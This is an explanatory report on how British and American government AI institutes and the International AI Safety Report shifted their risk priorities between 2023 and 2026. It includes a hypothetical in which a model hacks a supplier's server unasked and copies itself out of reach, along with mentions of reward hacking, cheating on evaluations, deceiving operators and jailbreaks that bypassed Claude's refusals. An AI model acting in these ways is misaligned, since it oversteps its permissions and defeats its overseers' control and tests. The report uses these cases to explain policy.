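# How government AI institutes and the International AI Safety Report changed which AI risks they put first, 2023 to 2026

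## The three bodies and how to tell that their priorities changed

General-purpose AI models can perform a wide variety of tasks, from drafting letters to finding errors in computer code. Since 2023 the British and American governments have run institutes that test the most capable of these models, known as frontier models, for dangers to the public. The UK institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute, originally the US AI Safety Institute, grew out of a 2023 presidential order and has since changed its name twice. An international group of scientists summarises the research on those dangers in the *International AI Safety Report* (the Report), which had an interim edition in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Each of the three has a risk framing, meaning the harms it selects,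 how it groups them and which it puts first. All three framings have changed since they began.

### Who pays, who is in charge and what each can compel

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. It says it receives £66 million a year in public funding, and it has more than 100 technical staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ran it at first. A reorganisation in July 2026, set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, moved it to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet.

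The UK institute has no power to compel anyone. In its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Developers give it access to models before release under voluntary agreements, and they can decline. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute still depends on the companies' goodwill. A committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers of access among ten critical gaps in British arrangements for AI safety in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). To fill that gap, ministers tabled a clause in October 2026 that would let them inspect AI companies and test their products, according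 to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

The US institute is federally funded and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director and has seventeen tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan. The institute cannot direct developers. Here too, companies submit their models by choice, and the standards the institute helps write are voluntary. The White House and the commerce secretary can redirect its work.

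### How an edition of the Report comes about

Governments that met at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreed to develop a shared account of the science of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The Report reviews existing research and includes no tests of its own. It makes no policy recommendations and has no authority over anyone.

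Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure for the second full edition. A team of more than 30 people drafts the text under the chair, two lead writers and the chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior academic advisers and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It also goes to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, which gives only technical feedback. The writers decide which comments to adopt, and the chair makes the final decision. Governments can therefore object to a passage but have no veto under this procedure.

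Even so, the UK institute and the Report are not independent of each other, so if both warn of the same risk in the same year, one may have taken the warning from the other. The Report's secretariat is in the UK institute (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), and the 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff there and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British Crown owns the Report's copyright, and Bengio sits on the UK institute's advisory board. In 2023 ministers expected the institute's research to inform the Report. A later ministerial statement on the institute's new name cited the Report for the warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

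The US institute is less closely connected to the International AI Safety Report. The panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. It had no US nominee, although researchers at American universities helped write the report.

### One model, several kinds of harm

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A hypothetical model that finds flaws in software can illustrate how these categories differ. Existing systems already have this skill. In a competition cited in the 2026 edition, an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps with little supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

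Suppose a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital's billing system. The model finds a flaw and writes code to exploit it. The criminal then breaks in, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. This is malicious use, or misuse, which means harm that people cause deliberately with AI. The steps from choosing the hospital to demanding the ransom make up a risk pathway, the sequence by which an AI system could lead to a given harm, including who acts at each step. Writing out the pathway shows where someone could interrupt it. The developer might train the model to refuse such requests, or the hospital might use the model to find and repair the flaw first.

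In another case, a software company has the same model check the company's product overnight. The model needs a file that it has no permission to read, so it finds a flaw in a supplier's server and breaks in to get the file, though nobody asked it to. This is a malfunction, which means harm from a system that behaves differently from how its developer or user intended. The model uses the same skill as in the hospital case and might do the same damage, but no criminal is involved, so screening customers for bad intentions would not help.

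Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is difficult or impossible. The overnight job would become one if the model had copied itself to machines that the company could neither find nor switch off. If an engineer notices in the morning and shuts the model down, it is an ordinary malfunction. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a type of malfunction, alongside everyday unreliability. Based on research published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

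Systemic risk comes from the wide use of AI across society, and it can arise without a criminal or a fault. Suppose thousands of firms adopt the model, stop hiring junior security staff and accept its findings without checking them. Every copy does what its owner wants, but together they harm employment and people's own judgement. The EU's AI Act instead uses the term for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so the hospital attack may well count as a "systemic risk" in an EU document.

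An institute that tests how well a model breaks into networks may be worried about a criminal using the model, about the model breaking in on its own while it runs a job overnight, or about both. The institute can shift its priority from one risk to the other and keep running much the same test, so an outsider who looks only at the test would miss the change.

### Five signs of a changed framing

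A change in a body's priorities can show in its name and legal mandate, its stated scope, what it tests and publishes, and where its staff and money go. For the Report, it can also show in the list and order of chapters.

An institute's name is the easiest sign of its priorities to change and the least reliable. In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, and AI security as the protection of AI systems from attack. Under those definitions, the hospital ransom is a safety problem. When the government announced the institute's present name, it listed cyberattacks and fraud among risks "with security implications", so the same crime now counted as a security problem. A mandate is better evidence than a name, but these mandates are also easy to rewrite, since the UK institute started from a policy paper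 and the US institute from an executive order.

Stated scope is more informative because it names harms. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* commits the US institute to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" seems to fit criminal misuse better than runaway AI agents, though it could cover any risk that a test can demonstrate. Statements of scope also vary with the audience. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) gave the same institute five focus areas, including the adoption of American AI and competition with China, and none of the five was a particular harm.

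The chapter list is the most compact form of the Report's framing, but its order doesn't rank the risks. The 2026 edition covers malicious use first, then malfunctions, then systemic risks. Within malicious use, scams and fake images come before biological weapons, which hardly means that the writers consider scams more harmful. Section length can suggest a different ranking from order. Loss of control comes sixth of eight risks but has the longest section, at about eight pages. The list is most useful for comparing editions, because adding or removing a risk's section, or moving a risk to another group, reflects a decision by the writers.

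Tests and publications show what people spent their time on, but they are incomplete evidence. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute also works with the national security agencies, and some of that work may never be published. A series of tests can also stop because a developer withholds a model, even if the institute's priorities have not changed.

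Staff and money are the hardest to change just for show, because a new team requires salaries and months of recruitment, but they are also the least visible. The £66 million is a total that isn't broken down by risk. The US institute's careers page lists six teams, including one for chemistry and biology and one for cyber, but doesn't give their sizes or budgets. None of the six was hiring at the end of September 2026.

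These signs can conflict because different people control them. Politicians choose names, officials draft statements of scope, researchers design tests, finance ministries set budgets, and companies decide what there is to test. The signs also change at different speeds.

The latest American renaming is the clearest case of an institute's name changing while its mandate stayed the same. In 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the institute six tasks. The CAISSI page lists the same six in the same order and almost the same words, with "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, which suggests a concern with criminals, but the institute's examples of its research in 2026 still included whether AI systems behave as intended, how to control them if they do not,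 and whether they can copy themselves and evade control.

An institute's work can also go beyond its mandate. The US institute's six tasks do not mention systems that misbehave on their own, but its agent security team assesses "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. The institute's blog has also carried an article on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Both are malfunctions, since no attacker is involved, so the mandate alone does not show all the risks the institute works on.

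When the signs conflict, tests and staffing deserve more weight than names and mission statements. Adding a risk to a list is also stronger evidence than leaving one off, because many of these lists give only examples.

### Evidence, events or politics

A change of framing can come from evidence, events or politics. Evidence means research and test results, such as a measurement showing that models now find flaws they used to miss. Events are incidents such as the attack on the hospital. Politics covers elections, new ministers, diplomacy and pressure from industry. These causes overlap, since a single attack produces both data for researchers and headlines for ministers. Three checks help to separate them.

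One kind of evidence is the reason that the body itself gave. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the 2025 change to the US institute by complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. He cited no test result or incident, so the natural first reading is that the change was political. The 2026 Report leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio explained this narrower scope by saying that the Report's rigour is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a United Nations panel would look at broader concerns. His explanation divides the work between the two bodies without claiming that bias or privacy had become less serious. Official reasons are still what a body wants the public to believe, and even a cited study doesn't rule out a political motive, because a minister can usually find one that supports the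 decision.

Timing can rule out a cause more reliably than it can establish one. The 2026 Report used research published before December 2025, so incidents in 2026 cannot explain what its chapters contain. But the fact that an event came before a change is only weak evidence that it caused the change, because developers release new models so often that some striking result will precede almost any announcement. A change that follows both a result and an election could have been caused by either.

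The most useful check is whether another body that saw the same evidence changed in the same way. For example, both institutes might see test results in which models break into servers without being told to. If both then begin to study the problem, the evidence is probably the reason. If only one does, the reason is more likely specific to that country, such as a new government or a different legal remit. The comparison has to use the same signs of change for both institutes, because a new name in London is not comparable to a new test in Washington.

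This check has limits too. Two governments may change their priorities in the same way because one copied the other, or because both wanted to please the same companies. Their priorities may diverge because one had access to a model that the other never saw, or held classified findings. Agreement between the UK institute and the Report only weakly supports the view that evidence changed their priorities, because they share staff and an adviser. Agreement between either of them and the US institute is stronger support, particularly on a risk not named in the US mandate.

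## The founding mandates and first tests, 2023 to 2024

When the British and American institutes opened in November 2023, their governments used the word "safety" to cover almost every harm then linked to AI, from biased decisions to humans losing control of machines. A year later the two institutes published their first joint tests, which tested for far fewer of those harms.

### Why Britain set up a taskforce

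OpenAI, an American company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published in October 2023, reported that GPT-4 scored around the human median on calculus questions, while its predecessor had scored below most people. The paper added that the pace of progress had surprised both forecasters and machine learning experts. Developers could not reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would have, and users often discovered them only after release.

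In March 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

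The British government announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, so the May statement came too late to explain its founding. The taskforce had three jobs: research on the safety of advanced AI, finding uses for AI in public services, and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced on 26 October that an institute would follow. On 2 November, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the institute would be the taskforce's more permanent successor. The institute inherited only the safety research, and the other two jobs stayed in her department.

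Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the institute's founding policy paper, which the UK government published the same day. The institute's mission was to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. This mission reflected a worry about speed more than about any particular harm. That helps explain why the early lists of harms were so long, since ministers who expected surprises had little reason to rule anything out.

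They had few measurements of severe harm to go on. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, and the discussion paper reported that existing models gave hackers only limited help, partly because they often made things up. The models' effect on biological and chemical dangers was also still limited, and no system could copy itself and survive on the internet unaided. The case for acting rested on how fast the models were improving and on what experts thought might come next.

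### Present harms and extreme risks at Bletchley

Officials wrote the discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and stressed that it was not government policy. They grouped the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms included unreliable information, job disruption and bias. Misuse included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation.

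They wrote that loss of control could happen in two ways. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until it became too difficult to take them back, or a system might act to increase its own influence. To do that, a system would need both a tendency to reduce human control and the ability to succeed despite countermeasures. A person might give the system such a goal, or training might produce one that nobody intended.

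Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), a law firm's summary, described a wide range of risks, from machines that threaten human existence to deepfakes that erode trust in information. In the days around the summit, people argued publicly about which of these risks should come first.

Critics wanted governments to deal first with harms that AI was already causing. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter to Sunak shortly before the summit that the event had sidelined the workers and communities whom AI affected most. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, argued in a speech in London on 1 November that the threat is already existential for an older person who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

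Others thought the extreme risks deserved the attention they were getting, or more. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, argued in its recommendations for the summit that a growing body of work showed how frontier models might evade human control by deceiving people. It considered the concerns behind the summit well supported by evidence, a more confident view than the British officials took. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many contributors worry about human extinction, gave the summit's agreed text "maybe B+" in the thread *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*. The commenter noted that the text did not mention an AI takeover or the death of everyone.

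Part of this dispute was about likelihood. The discussion paper reported that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others considered it a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic. The critics had the better evidence, since researchers had already documented medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients and models that reproduced stereotypes. Those who put extreme risks first pointed to how large the harm could be, and to the danger that a new ability would appear before anyone had prepared for it.

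The other part was some critics' argument that a focus on extreme risk distracts from present harms. The discussion paper mentioned this argument but did not answer it. A government can easily include both kinds of harm in a document, and the two compete only when somebody has to decide what a limited number of researchers will work on.

The countries at the summit handled the disagreement by dividing up the work. The UK government counted 28 countries, including the United States and China, that agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November along with the European Union. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories accepted that human rights, fairness, bias and privacy all needed attention, and welcomed other international forums' work on them. Their own agenda focused on frontier models, where they named deliberate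 misuse and "unintended issues of control" as risks and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The first day's discussions had a similar emphasis. The chairs' notes, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), cover misuse first, then unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only then the effects of AI on society.

So cyber and biology had already been singled out before either institute had published a test. The critics had won an acknowledgement that present harms mattered, but little of the summit's follow-up work dealt with those harms.

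### The UK institute's four areas

The policy paper of 2 November devoted more space to present harms than the Declaration had. The UK government named four areas that the institute's early tests would probably cover.

- **Dual-use capabilities** are skills that serve both harmless and harmful purposes. The institute would test whether models could help criminals with cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation or obtaining weapons.
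- **Societal impacts** covered psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
- **System safety and security** meant checking how easily people could get past a model's safeguards or steal the model itself.
- **Loss of control** meant looking for abilities such as deceiving human operators, self-replication and adapting to attempts to intervene. The institute might also track how well AI systems could help to build more powerful ones.

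Jobs were the main omission compared with the discussion paper. Donelan mentioned labour markets in her foreword, but the planned tests did not cover effects on employment. The paper also stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope", using "security" in the narrow sense the government then gave it.

Ministers argued that the state had to run some of these tests itself because only governments could evaluate matters of national security, which requires very sensitive knowledge. That argument applies much more to weapons and cyberattacks than to biased outputs, which universities and charities can study without secret information. The paper accordingly named outside bodies whose work the societal tests would build on, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It gave all four areas equal standing, although the institute had a special advantage in only some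 of them.

### The American order and its institute

President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. The order opens by warning that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation; displace workers; stifle competition; and endanger national security. The critics at Bletchley would have recognised four of these harms as already present. The opening passage does not mention loss of control.

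Loss of control appeared further on, in the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applies the term to large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. In its three examples, a model might make it much easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

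Biden's executive order mostly instructed federal agencies, but it also required companies developing dual-use foundation models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Biden directed the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to develop benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. Work on discrimination and employment went largely to other departments, including Justice and Labor. The order was broad, but NIST's part of it already leaned towards cyber and biology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

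The Commerce Department created the US institute within NIST in November 2023 to support the department's work under the order, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The institute's strategic vision, released in May 2024, included the goals of advancing the science of AI safety and spreading good practice. NIST summed it up in two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The scope was as wide as in Britain. The institute would work on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). Individual rights would naturally include freedom from discrimination.

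The US institute also had a diplomatic purpose from the beginning, well before officials put competition with China among its focus areas. When the US Commerce Department released the vision, it presented safety as a source of innovation and said that societies that uphold human rights should write the rules for AI.

The institute's next steps were narrower than its vision. In July 2024 it published draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, with voluntary practices for preventing people from using models to cause deliberate harm. The guidance did not cover biased decisions or accidents. In August the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, without which it could have tested only models already available to the public.

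### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

By February 2024, Britain's institute (UK AISI) was testing models before their release. In a progress report that month, the institute said it had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The fullest early results came from two exercises with the US institute, which tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released that December. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores describe only the AI of 2024.

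The two institutes tested Claude and o1 on biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development. They also tested the strength of Claude's safeguards, but not o1's. They ran separate tests during a limited period before each release and shared their findings with the developer.

Much of the testing used the model as an agent. The testers' software gave the model a task and a description of its tools, such as a command line. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out in an isolated virtual environment and returned the result. This cycle repeated until the model succeeded or reached a limit, which was 100 messages in the US cyber tests of o1. The institutes also gave the models written questions and had experts watch them at work.

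The cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must break into a system or solve a puzzle to find a hidden string of characters. The model had ten attempts at each challenge and passed if any attempt succeeded. This is a sensible way to measure danger because a criminal who fails can usually try again. The table shows the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, each beside the best score among the older models the institutes used for comparison.

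| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber challenges solved, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US test of improving machine learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

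On the British scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. On the US test of improving machine learning models, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the largest improvement humans had achieved.

Most of these differences are small. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted 14 tasks at apprentice level, so the seven points between Claude and the best older model amount to one task. The clearest advance was on the US cyber challenges, where o1 solved everything that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them could. Even that result had a large margin of error, as the technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gave a standard error of eight points for its 45% score. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools, which may have lowered its scores.

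The US institute tested the models' biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, such as finding the fault in an experimental procedure or reading a DNA sequence. Claude did much worse than human experts on laboratory procedures, gene cloning and scientific figures, but slightly better than them on DNA and protein sequences once it had suitable software. Better software also helped o1, which otherwise performed much like the older models. The questions measured research skills that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the testers noted that they had not directly examined knowledge of such weapons. The UK institute ran its own biology tests on both models but did not publish the results.

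The most worrying finding was that both institutes could routinely use "jailbreaks", prompts written to get past a model's refusals, to make Claude answer requests it should have refused. Other models had the same weakness, and companies have further ways to prevent misuse, so the result did not by itself show how dangerous Claude was. The institutes had also tested only what they called "a narrow set of domains", with limited time and money.

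### Which harms the tests left out

Cyber and biology dominated these tests, and nearly all of the stated concern was about people misusing the models. The tests still left out some kinds of misuse. The UK institute's plan included persuasion and disinformation, but the joint exercises tested neither. Its list of nine cyber skills included social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which it also did not test.

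The institutes tested autonomy as a skill, measuring how much a model could do by itself, and published little on whether it would misbehave. Agents had to work through many steps alone, and the tests of software and AI development were relevant to the 2023 concern about AI systems that help to build stronger ones. NIST, however, described those tests as a way to see whether AI could make other software more capable. Neither of NIST's two summaries reports a test of whether a model would deceive its operators, copy itself or resist correction, the abilities that the policy paper had listed under loss of control.

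The joint tests did not cover bias, discrimination, privacy or psychological harm. The outside experts who helped the US institute test o1 fit this pattern. According to NIST, they came from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, none of which is a civil rights or consumer protection agency.

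That is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because tests before release are poorly suited to studying harm to society. A program can check in seconds whether an agent has found a hidden string, but finding out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, or treats groups of applicants unequally, may require months of data from real users. The British policy paper had already said that some societal tests would take place after release. By February 2024 the institute had also recruited Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, as research director for societal impacts, which suggests that it took the subject seriously.

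The joint exercises were also a small part of the UK institute's work. It studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The two institutes planned the exercises together, so their choice of the same domains is not independent evidence that cyber and biology were the greatest dangers. It may show only that two governments with different mandates could cooperate most easily on these subjects.

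The claim that the UK institute's work had always been about security became important when the institute changed its name in 2025. The claim is largely right about the joint tests, if security includes criminal misuse, but it fits the founding mandate badly. Two of the four areas in the 2023 plan, societal impacts and loss of control, included serious harms that require no attacker, and the institute had hired a research director for one of them within four months of opening.

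## The UK institute drops "safety" for "security", 2025

The AI Safety Institute kept its original name for fifteen months. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said the new name better described work already under way. He also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which critics took as a change of policy. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the main statement of an international summit in Paris.

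### The Paris summit

Britain had called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called its own summit, which ended on 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the delegates in France that he had not come to talk about safety. In the speech, which the Spectator published, he said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A law firm's summary, Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), lists his four priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI and ensuring that workers benefited from its growth. Fox News reported that he also vowed that the United States would never restrict its citizens' right to free speech.

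The summit's statement promised an open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI. France, China and India signed it, and *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, counts 61 signatories, including regional blocs. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity and diversity. The British gave a different reason for not signing. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), Downing Street said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. A spokesman denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States.

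That explanation puzzled Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI's effects on society. He found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work with American partners. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the refusal could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. On that view, Britain wanted a tougher statement on dangerous capabilities.

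Kyle said much the same later that week in a television interview, which Brooksl reported for ITN. He said that Britain had accepted most of the main Paris statement and all of the summit's other agreements, but that the statement had not addressed his concerns about national security and the most advanced AI.

### Kyle's announcement and his letter to MPs

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he also launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. He instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly. Britain would share the results with its allies but not discuss them publicly. He had already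 cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as proof of how unpredictable innovation could be.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that it reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and enable crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would continue to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, on AI's scientific abilities, and with the National Cyber Security Centre.

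The harms in those examples all require someone who intends them, but near the end of the letter Kyle added a risk that does not. Citing the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, he warned that risks might come from malicious actors and also "from the models themselves", if people were no longer directing them. He wrote that the full extent of these risks was unknown, but that the country could not safely ignore them. He had gone further in Munich, saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", particularly if it were artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks.

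The government left that passage out of its press release, so it was easy to miss. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a Fortune article first published the evening before the speech, Meyer (2025) concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be concentrating on AI "running amok". The speech, the letter and the institute's later research all contradict his conclusion.

Ministers were less consistent about whether anything had changed. Kyle promised in the UK government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change", while officials described the announcement as a reset. On the same day as the letter, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. He wrote that its work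 "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The statement described existing practice, whereas the letter limited future work. In December, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which suggests that people inside the institute noticed a change.

### Why the name changed

Kyle mainly argued that AI had become more dangerous. He told the committee that the capabilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months. In Munich he cited the institute's own tests from 2024, in which models performed at PhD level for the first time on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and testers found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined. Outsiders could check little of this in February. According to the AI Security Institute's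 *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies until the end of that year.

Even if Kyle was right about the trend, it explains only part of what he did. More capable models are a reason to study weapons and cyberattacks more closely, but they do not make biased decisions less harmful. The test results he cited did not concern fraud or child abuse, so he relied on incidents for those. He said that thieves had used live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call and steal $25 million, and that reports of AI-generated child abuse material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation had quadrupled in a year.

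Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle similarly told ITN that he was rebranding the institute to be honest with the public about the work it already did on chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Their account fits the joint tests of 2024 better than it fits the founding plan. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Rishi Sunak had set up the institute to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Meyer pointed out that the institute had also invited grant applications on how AI could manipulate public opinion, or reinforce biases when used in transport and emergency services.

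Journalists instead linked the name change to US policy and the economy. Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with President Trump's approach to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* called Britain's refusal to sign in Paris the first indication of a new strategy. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* said the change seemed to hint that Britain would, like the United States, rely on lightly regulated innovation for growth.

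Kyle's mention of free speech is the best evidence of American influence. Free speech was not one of the four areas in the institute's 2023 plan, so he was ruling out work that the institute had hardly claimed to do. But Vance had spoken about free speech and bias in Paris. Kyle may have wanted to reassure American officials and companies that British testers would not judge their models' political opinions. He did not say so, and he could instead have been addressing people in Britain who worried about officials policing speech. He also warned at some length about loss of control, which a minister who only wanted to please Vance would probably have left out.

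The government explicitly linked the renaming to economic growth. Kyle said the changes would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy", and argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. In January the government had launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to make Britain one of the world's largest centres of AI. On the day of the renaming it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services.

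Each of these explanations accounts for a different part of the change. The test results justify more work on weapons and cyberattacks, and the incidents justify a team for crime. Politics best explains why ministers publicly excluded bias and free speech, since Kyle cited no finding that either had become less important.

### The dispute over bias

Birtwistle told the Independent that he was "deeply concerned" to see the government explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope. He said the government had previously promised to tackle a range of harms to people and society through the institute, and that it was unclear whether anyone else now had a plan for them. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Such a backlash would also undermine Kyle's aim of building public trust so that people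 would adopt the technology.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was particularly concerned about who decides which data developers use to train their models. If government withdrew from that decision, he argued, the largest internet companies would make it themselves.

Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias but had received no reply by the time he published. Kyle answered the question in his letter to Onwurah, writing that his department was already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, or ways for organisations to check that the AI they adopt is safe and responsible.

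This answers the charge that the government had abandoned the subject altogether. It is a less convincing substitute for what the institute could have done with its early access to models, because Kyle did not claim that either of the other programmes would test models before release or take problems directly to their developers. The institute's limited time would justify giving bias a low priority, but it would hardly justify publicly promising not to focus on it.

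The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected on different grounds. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, saw the UK institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence. She argued that such systems can themselves endanger national security, because attackers can exploit their flaws and extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the UK institute might investigate these risks, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to the approval of systems that were not ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships.

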